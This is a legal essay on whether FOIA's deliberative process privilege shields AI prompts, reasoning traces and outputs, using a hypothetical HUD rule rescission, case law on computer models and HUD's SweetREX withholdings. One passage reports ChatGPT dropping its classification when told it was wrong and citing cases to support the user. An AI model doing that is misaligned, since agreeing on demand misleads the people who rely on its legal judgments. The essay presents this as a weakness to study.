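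The standing rules the system applies to claims look like the agency's working law, but rules for choosing whom to investigate may not. In a 1997 case summarized by the Department of Justice, a judge let the Department of Education withhold "trigger figures" that alerted it to possible mismanagement of student aid. The judge rejected the claim that the figures were secret law because the department used them only for enforcement. The ruling rested on a different exemption, which the Supreme Court has since narrowed. The distinction could still matter for HUD's grant-spending tool, since a rule that denies a payment affects a grant recipient more directly than a threshold that selects a check for review.

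### A model justifies a decision already made

Suppose the housing agency publishes its rescission on Monday, and on Tuesday the analyst asks a model to give the best reasons for it. The output and the trace can't have influenced the decision, so under *Sears* neither is predecisional to it.

The agency's best response is that the analyst was working on a new decision about what to say in public. The D.C. Circuit's census ruling supports this, and so does an earlier case it cited, in which the court protected emails about how the FBI's director should defend an existing policy in a letter to the *New York Times*. If the analyst needed the reasons to include in a letter to Congress, the model's text would be predecisional to that letter. If she was only curious, or wanted something for the file, the agency could not identify a later decision.

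Even when there is a new decision, the protection doesn't cover what people write after making it. In the census case, two officials exchanged four emails between 6:27 and 6:58 p.m. on the day the letter went out, apparently after a secretary mailed it that afternoon. The D.C. Circuit sent those emails back to the trial judge, along with a fifth whose time the government hadn't given, because the government hadn't shown they were predecisional. A log that records the time of each prompt would make the same check easy.

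A model can write a plausible rationale for almost any decision within a minute, so requesters may often suspect that a justification is a pretext. The census case is little help to them. In 2019 the Supreme Court found that the Commerce Secretary's stated reason for the citizenship question, which relied largely on the Justice Department's letter, seemed "contrived". But the Campaign Legal Center cited no FOIA case recognizing an exception for pretextual documents and didn't develop an argument for one, so the D.C. Circuit had little reason to consider whether one should exist.

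### Whether adopting an output also adopts its trace

A trace doesn't normally become part of the decision. Express adoption under *Sears* requires the final document to incorporate or refer to a particular text, and the agency has no duty to identify afterwards which unnamed papers it drew on. An official who never opened a trace can hardly have endorsed it. The signed rescission in the heating file also relies on overlap with state inspection laws, which the trace doesn't mention, so the assistant secretary evidently had at least one reason that didn't come from the trace.

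The tenants' group could argue that a trace is more closely tied to its output than a staff memo is to a decision. The trace and output are one continuous text, so an agency that adopts the end should perhaps have to accept the beginning as its own. The group could cite *Coastal States*, which allows for informal adoption. The argument is most persuasive when the output is a bare conclusion and nobody at the agency wrote any reasons. But it assumes that the trace shows what actually produced the answer, and it would make the abandoned three-year option part of the agency's position, which is plainly wrong.

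The wording of the decision could change what the agency must release. If the assistant secretary had written "for the reasons in the attached analysis" and attached the summarized trace, she would have adopted the summary, and the agency could no longer withhold it under Exemption 5. The raw trace would remain a separate document, so the tenants' group would get only the summary's half page about costs, with nothing on the three-year option or what the leadership wanted.

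## How courts separate facts from opinion, including in computer models

Even if a trace came before the decision and the agency never adopted it, the agency still has to show that the trace is deliberative. Courts usually start from the rule that agencies must release facts and may withhold advice and opinion. The Supreme Court endorsed this rule in *EPA v. Mink* (1973), saying that purely factual memos, and facts that an agency can separate from the advice around them, would generally be available. In *Assembly of the State of California v. United States Department of Commerce* (1992), the Ninth Circuit reasoned that an agency has a legitimate interest in shielding its preliminary opinions, but not in keeping the public ignorant of the facts it worked from.

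The rule settles most disputes, but sometimes releasing a fact would reveal an opinion. In *Wolfe*, the case about pending health regulations, the requesters said they wanted only titles and dates. The U.S. Department of Justice reported at the time that the D.C. Circuit refused to apply the rule "mechanically", because those titles and dates would have shown which proposals had won approval at each stage. In a 1987 case about a draft Air Force history, the same court gave more weight to the effect of releasing the material than to its nature, according to the department. Anyone who compared the draft with the published book could have seen what the editors changed.

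### When choosing facts is a judgment

Suppose the housing agency's analyst had picked ten of the tenants' complaints and sent them to her boss. Every sentence would report a fact, but her selection would show what she thought mattered.

The leading case on selection is the D.C. Circuit's *Montrose Chemical Corporation of California v. Train* (1974). Hearings on the pesticide DDT produced a record of more than 9,200 pages. EPA staff condensed it into two papers, one on DDT's risks and one on its benefits, for the agency's head, William Ruckelshaus. He then canceled DDT's registrations, reversing the hearing examiner. Montrose asked for the papers and argued they were factual, since everything in them came from the public record.

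The court let the EPA withhold both. It reasoned that separating relevant evidence from irrelevant evidence takes judgment, even if the staff copied the evidence word for word. The company already had the facts, so the papers would show it only which ones the staff had told Ruckelshaus were important. The court compared the staff to a judge's law clerks, who sift a long record so that the judge can concentrate on what matters.

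The court limited its ruling in a way that could help someone asking for a trace. Ruckelshaus had published a 50-page decision, and the public had access to the whole record. If some facts had appeared only in the staff's papers, the court said, the government would have had to release them separately from the analysis. In the heating file, the finding that complaints fell by a third may appear only in the trace, because the model calculated it from the letters.

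The D.C. Circuit gave this reservation less weight in *Mapother v. Department of Justice* (1993). Justice Department staff had searched archives in the United States and abroad to write a report on the wartime activities of Kurt Waldheim, a former UN secretary-general who had become president of Austria. The Attorney General used the report to decide whether to bar Waldheim from the country. The requesters argued that *Montrose* covered only facts that were already public. The court answered that what mattered in *Montrose* was the link between the summaries and the decision. It let the department withhold most of the report because the staff had selected the facts for an official making a discretionary decision.

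The judges also read the report in private and found that the privilege didn't cover one section, a chronology of Waldheim's military service. It listed his ranks, postings, wounds and leave from 1936 to 1945, with no point of view, and included every known fact in those categories. The department could withhold it only if it showed that another exemption applied. So if a model lists every heating complaint by date, the housing agency will have trouble withholding the list. If the model instead picks out the dozen most persuasive complaints for the assistant secretary, the agency can cite the court's ruling that the privilege covered the rest of the Waldheim report.

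The purpose of the selection also matters. In an earlier case that *Mapother* distinguishes, the D.C. Circuit ordered the release of a Justice Department report on an FBI informant. Staff had written the report only to give the Attorney General facts to pass on to Congress, so it didn't show his deliberations.

### Technical choices and elastic numbers

Almost any record involves some choice, so a rule that protected every choice would protect nearly everything. The D.C. Circuit addressed this problem in *Petroleum Information Corporation v. Department of the Interior* (1992). A company had asked the Bureau of Land Management for a computer file of public land descriptions that was to become part of a new records system. The bureau called the file an unfinished draft. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the court, rejected the claim. She accepted that even "the most mundane material" reflects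 some discretion, but the bureau's choices about codes and formats were technical. The exemption required discretion significant enough that disclosure could realistically make officials less candid.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Applying the "Forseeable Harm" Standard Under Exemption Five* (1994) told agencies to take the decision seriously. Under its interpretation, a policy judgment is a strong reason to apply the exemption, and agencies have much less room to withhold records of routine decisions.

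The distinction matters for traces because agencies use models for both kinds of work. Suppose a model checks grant spending and generates a paragraph on whether an invoice for paint counts as maintenance or construction. That takes judgment, but hardly about policy. The heating trace is about whether a rule should exist, so the housing agency can't lose on the ground that the trace doesn't concern policy.

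A numerical estimate can look like a fact and still contain a lot of opinion. In *Quarles v. Department of the Navy* (1990), a reporter wanted the Navy's estimates of the cost of basing a battleship group at each of seven ports. The D.C. Circuit let the Navy withhold them because they rested on "a complex set of judgments" about future needs and possible suppliers.

The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result for numbers from a statistical model. The Census Bureau knew that the 1990 census had missed many people, especially in minority groups. It surveyed 170,000 housing units, sorted the people it found into 1,392 categories, and calculated how far the census had miscounted each category. It then applied these corrections to nearly five million city blocks and other small areas. The Commerce Secretary decided to keep the original count, but California's legislature asked for the adjusted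 figures to use in drawing electoral districts.

The court upheld an order to release the adjusted figures. It treated deliberation and fact as two ends of a continuum and placed the figures closer to fact, because they revealed nothing about why the Secretary preferred the other set. The case was easy because the department had published its method and almost all of its internal advice. The court also found that the figures were barely predecisional, since they had played no meaningful part in the decision.

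The department had warned that the adjusted figures might be wrong for particular places. The court replied that inaccuracy isn't a basis for an exemption. Agencies will be tempted to make the same argument about traces, because models make mistakes, and under this ruling it should fail. But a requester can't win by pointing to mistakes either, because the court in *Montrose* said that staff errors, even gross ones, were part of the protected process.

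The sum of costs in the heating trace could count as either fact or opinion. If the model added up figures from the agency's table, the sum is as factual as the census data. If the model projected what landlords would spend on inspections over ten years, the agency could argue that the sum is opinion, like the Navy's estimates.

### What the EPA's OMEGA model computed

The closest precedents involve an older kind of model, a program that applies set equations to data to simulate something like a car market. The most important precedent concerns OMEGA, which the EPA built to help set greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The law requires the agency to consider what a standard will cost carmakers and how long they need to comply. But the EPA doesn't tell carmakers how to comply, and they can combine engines, tires, transmissions and hybrid systems in an almost infinite number of ways. OMEGA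 predicts which combinations they will choose and at what cost.

To start a run, staff fill in spreadsheets with the vehicles on the market, the available technologies and their costs, expected fuel prices, and the standard they want to test. Small programs called pre-processors organize this data, for example by grouping technologies that carmakers tend to adopt together. The core model then calculates what each manufacturer's cars and trucks must achieve. It applies different combinations of technologies to the manufacturer's fleet until it finds the cheapest way to meet the standard. The results go into more spreadsheets, and post-processors put them into a readable form.

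The EPA had relied on OMEGA since 2010 and had published five versions of it. In August 2018, the EPA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed freezing the standards at their 2020 level through 2026. They based the proposal on a Department of Transportation model instead of OMEGA, although the EPA had told the White House budget office about four months earlier that the department's model consistently overestimated the cost of compliance. Two environmental groups, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and the Environmental Defense Fund, requested the latest version of OMEGA. The EPA gave them the input files, pre-processors and post-processors but withheld the core.

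### Why two courts disagreed about the core

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled for the EPA. The environmental groups had called the model's core an accounting program that performed preset sums. Judge Castel replied that someone had to choose its algorithms and analytical tools, and that those choices were judgments about how to analyze the data. He thought the core was even more deliberative than the Navy's cost estimates because it was itself a set of judgments rather than the product of one.

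Castel also worried that, because earlier versions were public, anyone could compare the new code with the old and see what staff had changed. The EPA gave the example of a component that would predict how car buyers respond to changes in price and fuel economy. People might infer from whether the new version included it how important the EPA considered consumer choice. Releasing only the compiled program, which people can run but can't read, wouldn't have solved the problem, because EPA staff had put it through a free decompiler and recovered code that worked identically.

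The Second Circuit reversed this decision in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2020). Judge Lynch examined OMEGA stage by stage and concluded that any subjective agency views were in the input files. The inputs set the assumptions and goals of each run, and the programmers had written very few numbers into the core. He called the core "a specialized calculator" that made the same calculations every time.

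The EPA's example weakened its case. The last public version of OMEGA already contained the consumer component, but it was switched off, and the setting that controlled it was in an input file the EPA had given to the groups. The presence of a tool in the core therefore didn't show that the EPA was using it, let alone why staff had built it. Lynch concluded that the core could at most reveal which tools the agency had available.

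This is the better reading of what the core could reveal, but the ruling is narrow. The Second Circuit said that algorithms may reflect policy judgments and that an agency with stronger evidence might be able to withhold them. It did not decide whether the EPA could have withheld the input files, which the agency had already released, or the outputs, which the groups hadn't requested. An agency could therefore quote Lynch's remark about the inputs to defend withholding its prompts. The decision also binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

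### Software, drafts and unused runs

The EPA had relied on two earlier rulings by trial judges in Washington, whose decisions don't bind other courts. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided one of them, *Cleary, Gottlieb, Steen & Hamilton v. DHHS*, in 1993. The law firm was defending a Japanese manufacturer against claims that its dietary supplement, L-tryptophan, had caused a rare illness. It wanted the programs that Rossanne Philen, a government researcher, had written to analyze impurities in the supplement.

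The government first argued that a program isn't a record, since it only tells a computer what to do. The judge disagreed because Philen had tailored her programs to her data, "unlike generic word processing or prefabricated software". But he let the government withhold them because Philen had testified that she kept changing them as she revised her hypotheses, so the code showed how her thinking had developed. The Second Circuit distinguished the case because OMEGA's core gave only "highly abstract insights" into the EPA's deliberations.

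The other Washington case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Goodrich Corporation v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), supports only half of the rule people sometimes cite it for, that draft models are secret and finished ones public. The EPA was investigating contaminated groundwater in Rialto, California, and a company that had once occupied the site asked for two models. One, still in development, simulated how groundwater moved. The court let the EPA withhold it because staff were still selecting and calibrating the data, and their choices might not match the agency's eventual view. The EPA planned to publish the finished version within months.

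The other model, which was finished, simulated how a chemical seeped down through about 420 feet of soil. The EPA claimed it was lawyers' work product and didn't invoke the deliberative process privilege. The court ordered its release because the EPA had shown the results to a state water board, whose lawyer passed them on to the company's lawyers. The court also remarked that the model contained facts and wasn't a draft, which helps requesters somewhat, but it didn't rule that finished models can't be deliberative.

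The case closest to a reasoning trace involves runs of a computer model. In *Reilly v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, a 2006 case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, the state's attorney general sought records about a federal rule on mercury from power plants. The EPA had used the Integrated Planning Model, a commercial program that finds the cheapest way for the power industry to meet demand under given limits. The agency published the runs that supported its rule, a cap-and-trade scheme, but withheld the outputs of others, including runs on two versions of a stricter approach that would have set technology-based limits. The EPA's inspector general had found that senior officials' biases led to the suppression of evidence, including several runs.

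The magistrate judge held a hearing to learn how the program worked and acknowledged strong arguments on both sides. The outputs would reveal the inputs, and therefore some of the staff's thinking. But he observed that any investigator's questions show what the investigator considered important. He described the runs as "investigative tools that generate raw data" and ordered their release. An EPA supervisor had testified that he would do fewer exploratory runs if he had to justify each one, and the judge answered that FOIA required him only to release them. In a footnote, the judge distinguished the runs from emails in which staff discussed what inputs to use.

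In 1971, however, the D.C. Circuit suggested in a remark quoted in *Montrose* that an agency might be able to withhold a factual report that answers an executive's specific questions, because the report would expose what the executive was considering. The court didn't apply this idea in that case, but an agency could cite it when an official has asked a model a specific factual question.

### Matching a language model to OMEGA

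A language model also has a fixed part, inputs and runs, so a court could try to reason from these cases by matching each part to its counterpart.

| In the EPA's models | In a language model | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| The core program | The weights, billions of numbers set in training that determine how probable each next token is | They stay the same from one question to the next |
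| The input files | The prompt, including any documents supplied | The agency's assumptions and aims enter here |
| A run | The trace and output for one prompt | Each depends on both the fixed part and the inputs |

The comparison works reasonably well for the weights. A commercial model's weights reflect many judgments about what makes a good answer, but those judgments are the developer's and reveal nothing about the agency's deliberations. Under the reasoning in *Cleary*, generic software may not be an agency record at all. The answer changes if the agency trains a model itself. Suppose its staff label a thousand old grant applications as acceptable or unacceptable, and the agency adjusts a model's weights to match their labels. Anyone who ran the model on test applications could infer the staff's opinions, though nobody could read them directly in the weights. The agency could then rely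 on the Second Circuit's reservation about algorithms that reflect policy judgments.

Prompts fit the comparison even better. The analyst's remark that the leadership wants the heating rule gone is the kind of subjective view that Lynch found in the inputs. Prompts also tend to change during a project, as Philen's programs did. If an analyst rewrites her question eight times as her view of the rule develops, the versions show how her thinking changed, and *Cleary* supports withholding them. *Goodrich*, which concerned a draft groundwater model, similarly supports withholding standing instructions that staff are still testing, but that support is much weaker once the agency has put the instructions into daily use.

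The documents attached to a prompt are usually factual, so to withhold them the agency would have to argue that their selection was deliberative. If the analyst chose which complaints to attach, the agency can cite *Montrose*. If a search tool found them automatically because their wording resembled her question, the selection reveals little about anyone's view of the rule.

The natural comparison for the trace is the mercury runs. The requester would argue that the agency entered assumptions, a program computed the results, and the agency must release them even though they reveal what it asked. That is a good argument for releasing the arithmetic in the heating trace and the finding about complaints.

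### Where the comparison fails

OMEGA judged every combination of technologies by one measure, cost, which the EPA had chosen in advance. In a trace, the model generates considerations that nobody specified and weighs them. The passage on inspections every three years is about whether a weaker rule would keep most of the benefit at a lower cost. If an employee had written it, it would plainly be policy advice. The judge in *Reilly* could separate the program's runs from the staff's emails because the runs were numbers and the emails were discussion. A trace is also produced by a computation, but it reads like discussion.

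The tenants' group could reply that the resemblance to an email is superficial. OMEGA also tried and discarded many options before reaching its answer, and nobody would treat a rejected combination of tires and transmissions as the EPA's opinion. None of these cases decides whether text that no official wrote can count as an opinion, but the judges generally cared about what release would reveal about officials' thinking. By that standard, the three-year option should be hard to withhold if the model came up with it unprompted. If the analyst had asked about it, the passage would show that the agency was considering a compromise, and the agency would have a much stronger claim to withhold it.

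A judge has to read the trace alongside the prompt to know which of these happened. That wasn't necessary with OMEGA, because the subjective material stayed in the spreadsheets and the EPA could release the core without it. A trace mixes the inputs with the computation. The heating trace refers to what the leadership wants only because the analyst mentioned it. The mercury runs also revealed inputs, but those were assumptions about matters like fuel prices and emissions caps. An official's private remark is much closer to what the privilege exists to protect, so a court that ordered the release of a whole trace as "raw data" would be going further than the court did in *Reilly*.

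The same problem affects summaries. If the assistant secretary has a model condense 9,000 pages of public comments on the heating rule, an agency lawyer would argue that *Montrose* covers the summary as it would one written by staff. But if the prompt asked only for the main points, the selection reflects the model's training, and comparing the summary with the comments would not reveal the judgment of anyone at the agency. If the prompt asked for the comments that best support rescission, the comparison would reveal that instruction. The agency's case for withholding the summary therefore depends on how much its staff steered the model, and to make that case it would have to describe the prompt in some detail.

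OMEGA made the same calculations every time, so anyone who had the core and the inputs could reproduce the results, but a language model usually picks its tokens partly at random. If the housing agency released its prompt and withheld the trace, the tenants' group could enter the same prompt into the same model and get a different trace, perhaps one that recommended inspections every three years. The group therefore needs the original trace more than the environmental groups needed OMEGA's outputs. But because of the randomness, a trace records only one of many answers the model could have given, which makes it less like the data in *Reilly*. If the analyst ran the prompt five times and filed only the trace that supported rescission, her choice was also a judgment, and the agency could argue that releasing all five would expose it.

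## Sorting a reasoning trace sentence by sentence

When a trace mixes arithmetic with advice, the agency can't withhold the whole document, because FOIA requires it to release "any reasonably segregable portion of a record" after deleting the exempt parts. The housing agency would therefore have to go through the eleven pages of the heating trace and decide which passages it can black out.

### The duty to separate facts from advice

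Congress added this duty in 1974. Before then, according to the Department of Justice's *The "Reasonable Segregation" Obligation* (1993), agencies sometimes made one decision about each document, so they could withhold a whole report because a few passages were exempt. In 2016 Congress told agencies to consider partial release whenever they can't release a record in full. The department notes that an agency must normally show how much it deleted and under which exemption, at the place of the deletion if that's technically feasible.

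An agency can still withhold facts that are "inextricably intertwined" with exempt material. The leading case on this exception is the D.C. Circuit's *Mead Data Central, Inc. v. United States Department of the Air Force* (1977). Mead Data wanted seven documents connected with the Air Force's negotiations for a license from West Publishing. The Air Force swore that the documents contained no facts it could reasonably separate, but gave no reasons. Yet one was only a running summary of offers and counteroffers, which West already knew.

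The court sent the case back and said that in future agencies should explain why they can't separate the material, what proportion of the document isn't exempt, and how that part is spread through the text. If only a tenth isn't exempt and it's scattered line by line, a court might let the agency withhold the whole document, since editing would be expensive and leave meaningless phrases. If a large share isn't exempt and it falls into logical groups, the agency needs much stronger proof to justify withholding it all.

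Facts can be intertwined with advice in two ways. Separating them may take a lot of work and leave only scraps, or it may be easy but reveal the opinion beside them. An agency will have trouble arguing that sorting a single trace is too much work. FOIA Wiki's *Releasing Records* describes a case in which the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, thought that even a line-by-line review of 36 pages didn't appear unreasonable. An agency also can't withhold a sentence just because it thinks the requester would find it useless. The Department of Justice's FOIA guide cites a 2008 ruling that an agency's duty to release information doesn't depend on whether the information would help the requester.

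Judges have to consider the question too. In 1992 and 1993 the D.C. Circuit sent back four cases because it saw too little evidence that agencies had separated what they could. The Department of Justice reports that one of the cases concerned surveys of Air Force working conditions, which the Air Force had withheld under the deliberative process privilege.

### Ten sentences from the heating trace

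Suppose one page of the heating trace consists of the ten sentences below. Under a strict reading of the exemption, the agency can withhold only words that give an opinion, propose or weigh an option, or reveal what an official thinks. Under a generous reading, it can also withhold facts if selecting them or working them out took judgment. Both readings treat the model's opinions as if an employee had written them, which a court might not accept.

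| Sentence in the trace | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|
| The program's statute requires landlords to keep heating systems in safe working order. | Release | Release |
| The cost table gives an average price of $180 per inspection. | Release | Release |
| With 40,000 buildings inspected every year, the rule costs landlords about $7.2 million a year. | Release | Release |
| If prices rise by 3% a year, the cost over ten years will be about $83 million. | Release | Withhold |
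| Complaints about heating fell by a third under the rule. | Release | Withhold |
| Of the 600 complaints, 40 mention carbon monoxide, and the memo should concentrate on those. | Release the first half | Withhold |
| Inspections every three years would cost $2.4 million a year and probably keep most of the safety benefit. | Withhold | Withhold |
| Annual inspections catch faults sooner, but for newer boilers that is hard to justify at this price. | Withhold | Withhold |
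| The user says the leadership wants the rule gone, so a memo recommending a compromise may be unwelcome. | Withhold | Withhold |
| The memo should recommend rescinding the rule because of its cost. | Withhold | Withhold |

The tenants' group would get five sentences and half of a sixth under the strict reading, but only three under the generous one. It could get most of what those three contain from the statute and the cost table.

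The readings differ on the $83 million projection because it includes an assumption about prices. The agency would cite the Navy's port estimates, but those involved many judgments, while this figure rests on one stated assumption. The group should probably win, unless the 3% came from an official's confidential view of where prices were heading.

The fall in complaints is a fact that appears nowhere else in the file, so the DDT ruling favors releasing it. The agency could reply that using complaints to measure whether the rule works was a judgment. That seems to me a weak ground for secrecy, because almost anyone assessing the rule would count the complaints.

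The agency can easily delete the advice from the carbon monoxide sentence, but the rest of the sentence still hints at it. If the trace counts only the complaints about carbon monoxide, a reader may guess that the model thought they mattered most. Under the generous reading, the agency can withhold the number because of that hint, but under the strict reading it has to release the number, since a reader can't tell from the count alone what the memo should say.

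The sentence on inspections every three years shows how a fact can reveal the opinion beside it. If the agency released only the $2.4 million and deleted the rest, anyone could divide $7.2 million by that figure and work out which option was deleted. The agency can therefore withhold the figure even though it's simple arithmetic.

The sentence about the leadership looks partly factual because it reports what the user wrote. But releasing that part would expose the analyst's private remark about her superiors' wishes, so the sentence's grammatical form is a poor guide to whether it should be released.

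The sentences that the agency must release are all at the top of this page, so the agency couldn't argue that they are too scattered to separate. Real traces are often less tidy. A model may propose an option, recheck a sum, drop the option and return to it two pages later. The more often it does this, the more the trace resembles the D.C. Circuit's example of facts scattered line by line.

### How well lawyers agree

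In *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*, Baron, Sayed and Oard (2021) measured a gap like the one between these two readings, but between two FOIA lawyers reading real records rather than invented sentences. They needed deliberative documents that were already public, so they used the Clinton White House files of two officials, Elena Kagan and Cynthia Rice. Baron, himself a FOIA lawyer, labeled about 2,700 paragraphs as privileged, factual or trivial (such as email headers and signature blocks).

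A second lawyer independently labeled one batch of 447 paragraphs. The two agreed on 372, or 83%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Baron and colleagues call this substantial, but in most of the disagreements his colleague marked the paragraph as privileged and Baron did not. Baron would have withheld 166 paragraphs, little more than a third of the batch, while his colleague would have withheld 229, about half.

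Many of the disputes were about talking points for officials about to announce a policy, which judges have also disagreed about. In 2018 one federal judge in Washington protected talking points because staff need to know their advice will stay private, while another thought this would exempt too many public statements from FOIA. When the two lawyers met to settle their 75 disagreements, they decided 62 in favor of withholding.

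This task was easier than a real review because the lawyers labeled whole paragraphs, treated every document as a draft, and didn't have to consider whether release would cause harm. Even so, two specialists could disagree about much of the same page. The housing agency's FOIA officer and the tenants' lawyer, who have opposing interests, would probably disagree more.

### Early attempts with software

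Baron and colleagues also trained programs to imitate the lawyers' labels, using methods that were standard before large language models, such as counting the words in each paragraph and learning which words tend to appear in privileged text. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of privileged paragraphs a program finds with the share of the paragraphs it flags that are privileged. A perfect score is 100%.

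The best programs scored between about 70% and 83% when the training and test paragraphs came from the same official's files and the same reviewer had labeled them. The two lawyers' labels have an F1 of about 81% against each other. Scores fell sharply when programs were tested on a different official's files. A program trained on Kagan's files scored at most 57% on Rice's, and one trained on Rice's scored at most 54% on Kagan's. Marking every one of Kagan's paragraphs as privileged would have scored 49%.

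The trivial paragraphs had made the task look easier than it was. In tests without them, the best programs no longer did better than marking everything as privileged when either the reviewer or the official changed. They had apparently learned much more about one official's files and one reviewer's habits than about deliberation in general.

In *Using ChatGPT for the FOIA Exemption 5 Deliberative Process Privilege* (2023), Baron, Rollings and Oard tested ChatGPT-3.5, which needed no training on the files. They gave it the 1,719 nontrivial paragraphs one at a time, with five different prompts. Its best F1 score was 58%, below the 62% from marking every paragraph as exempt. It did best when the prompt included details such as who had sent the document to whom.

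Some of its mistakes concerned policy options, which are common in reasoning traces. One memo described two ways to compensate uranium miners with lung cancer. ChatGPT classified one option as a final decision that the agency would have to release and the other as protected advice, though both were proposals awaiting a decision. When Baron and colleagues told it that both options were factual, it agreed and cited cases in support. An agency that asks such a model to justify a withholding will probably get a justification even if the withholding is unlawful.

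These results are now mainly of historical interest because ChatGPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models. But the labels are still useful, and later researchers have built on them.

### A small model that runs inside the agency

Larooij and Graus used a version of the same White House papers in which other researchers had labeled each sentence instead of each paragraph. A sentence counted as deliberative only if it was deliberative on its own. This gave 1,291 deliberative sentences, or 29% of the total. Larooij and Graus were especially interested in Qwen3.5 9B because it's small enough to run on an agency's own hardware, so staff don't have to send unreleased documents to an outside company.

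Their best setup for that model added five labeled examples to the step-by-step prompt, chosen from sentences the model had previously got wrong. With this setup, the model found 80% of the deliberative sentences and missed about 260. Of the sentences it flagged, 54% were deliberative and about 870 were not. Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well when they simply asked it the question. Larger models might do better, but these scores measure agreement with one set of labels, and the lawyers' disagreements suggest that another expert would have labeled some sentences differently.

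Larooij and Graus think missing a sensitive sentence is worse than flagging too many, and they judged the setups mainly on that basis. This makes sense for a tool that only advises a reviewer. But FOIA requires agencies to release facts they can reasonably separate from exempt material, so an agency that treated the flags as final decisions would routinely break the law.

Among the sentences that all eight prompting methods classified correctly, 85% of the deliberative ones contained a first-person word such as "I" or "we", compared with 35% of the others. Verbs such as "could" and "should" appeared in 75% of the deliberative sentences and 17% of the others.

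Those clues could mislead software that classifies sentences in traces. Models often write sentences like "I should multiply $180 by 40,000", which has a first-person word and "should" but contains no policy advice. Software could also miss deliberative sentences that lack the usual clues, such as one in the White House papers that began "Give all primary civil authority to HCFA" (a federal health agency). I expect both problems to make software less accurate on traces than on memos, though these experiments tested only documents that people wrote.

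### Reviewing traces thousands of words long

An eleven-page trace might contain about 275 sentences. If 29% of them were deliberative, as in the White House papers, and the small model did as well as it did there, it would miss about 16 deliberative sentences and wrongly flag about 53 others. A reviewer would still have to check every page, but the software could help by highlighting passages likely to be deliberative or catching inconsistent decisions about the same figure on different pages.

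Reading sentences separately is also difficult because the sentence on the three-year option doesn't show whether the analyst asked about that option. Either a judge or software would need the prompt to find out.

Agencies under pressure often don't review records sentence by sentence. According to Baron and colleagues, the initial review often ends up document by document, and reviewers go paragraph by paragraph only on appeal. If the ten sentences in the table formed one paragraph, and the agency withheld any paragraph containing advice, the tenants' group would get none of them. The size of the unit reviewed can therefore affect how much of a trace is released more than whether the reading is strict or generous.

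A reviewer can sort one disputed trace carefully by hand, probably in a few hours. An agency that keeps every trace its staff generate has much more to review, because 2,000 traces of eleven pages each would come to 22,000 pages. Courts sometimes excuse agencies from that much work. The Department of Justice describes a case in which an agency would have needed eight work-years to find the nonexempt documents in millions of pages, and less than 1% of what it had reviewed was releasable. But in 2021 a judge in Washington ruled that burden alone did not excuse the department itself from sorting through 3,416 files. A requester who asks for the traces behind one decision is therefore much more likely to get a sentence-by-sentence review than one who asks for a year's worth.

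## Whether an exchange with a machine is deliberation

Separating the facts in the heating trace from the advice is useful only if a court would treat a model's advice like an employee's. HUD has claimed the deliberative process privilege for AI prompts and for what it calls "deliberative AI input", so it may soon have to persuade a court to do something similar. Its critics say that nobody can deliberate with software.

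### The HUD withholdings

The best-known tool behind the dispute is SweetREX. Affiliates of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, developed it at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes a presentation to HUD staff in the summer of 2025. The tool would analyze every HUD regulation and recommend keeping it or deleting all or part of it. Lawyers would review the recommendations, and agency staff would make the final decision.

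Staff who disagreed with an elimination were asked to enter their reasons in a spreadsheet. The passages of the instructions that FedScoop quotes contain no request to staff who agreed. So if HUD eliminated a rule and nobody objected, the model's text might be the only analysis on file. It's unclear whether HUD has rescinded any rule on the tool's recommendation, and the department's public inventory of AI uses doesn't list the tool.

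Democracy Forward, a nonprofit legal organization, began requesting records on the government's use of AI in March 2025. In June it sued HUD and the State Department for producing nothing, as it announced in *Administration is Violating Public’s Right to Know How AI is Being Used*. It sent HUD another request on August 15, reproduced in its complaint (Democracy Forward, 2025). The request covered emails, messages and attachments of Secretary Scott Turner, Sweet, another DOGE member, Scott Langmack, and several others, if they contained terms such as "ChatGPT", "LLM" or "SweetREX". HUD wrote in September that it would miss even its extended deadline. Democracy Forward offered to narrow the request, and on October 1 it sued HUD and three other agencies.

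HUD later identified more than 100 documents that it was withholding. WIRED's *DOGE Used AI for Housing Policy. The Government Won’t Say How*, published on July 14, 2026, listed some of the file names and HUD's reasons. HUD withheld nearly all of the documents under Exemption 5, and in many cases the stated reason was simply "deliberation of process". For a handful, the reasons referred to AI. The table gives three of those, along with a file whose name mentions prompts but which HUD withheld on other grounds:

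| File name | HUD's reason | What the name suggests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT defined Econ Analysis approach 11 10 25.docx | "deliberative AI input" | A method of economic analysis that a GPT model proposed, perhaps on November 10, 2025 |
| Prompt.pdf | "deliberation of AI prompt" | A prompt that someone saved as a document |
| PROMPT+AB2(alr)+ab.dox | "deliberation of AI prompt" | A prompt that several people edited, if the letters are their initials |
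| DFR Template_Workflow Prompt Directory (3).pdf | "deliberation of regulatory changes" and "presidential communications privilege" | A collection of prompts for producing rules, since DFR probably stands for "direct final rule", a rule that an agency issues without first proposing it for comment |

These names are thin evidence, but they show how ambiguous HUD's labels are. The document that HUD called an "input" may contain a model's output. "Deliberation of AI prompt" could describe an official's exchange with a chatbot or an email argument between colleagues about how to word a prompt. Such an argument is deliberation in the ordinary sense, so protecting the emails requires no new theory. Most of the public criticism assumes that HUD meant the exchange with the chatbot.

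John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told WIRED that "there is no AI exemption under FOIA". He accepted that the privilege might cover deliberation among human staff but not an exchange between a person and a chatbot, because "AI systems, computers are not entitled to candor". Dan McGrath, a lawyer at Democracy Forward, argued that existing privileges are meant to encourage officials to share candid views. Harper pointed out that HUD had no apparent Justice Department guidance or precedent for its claim. She warned that if writing a prompt is privileged, agencies could hide nearly every policy, since an algorithm will have touched it.

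Mark Fagan, a lecturer at the Harvard Kennedy School, was more sympathetic to HUD. He thinks agencies should currently say when they use AI to assess policy. But he compared consulting a model to searching Google for how others have handled a problem, which he wouldn't disclose either. He added that working through a question often takes several prompts, so "from a technical perspective I think much of it is deliberative".

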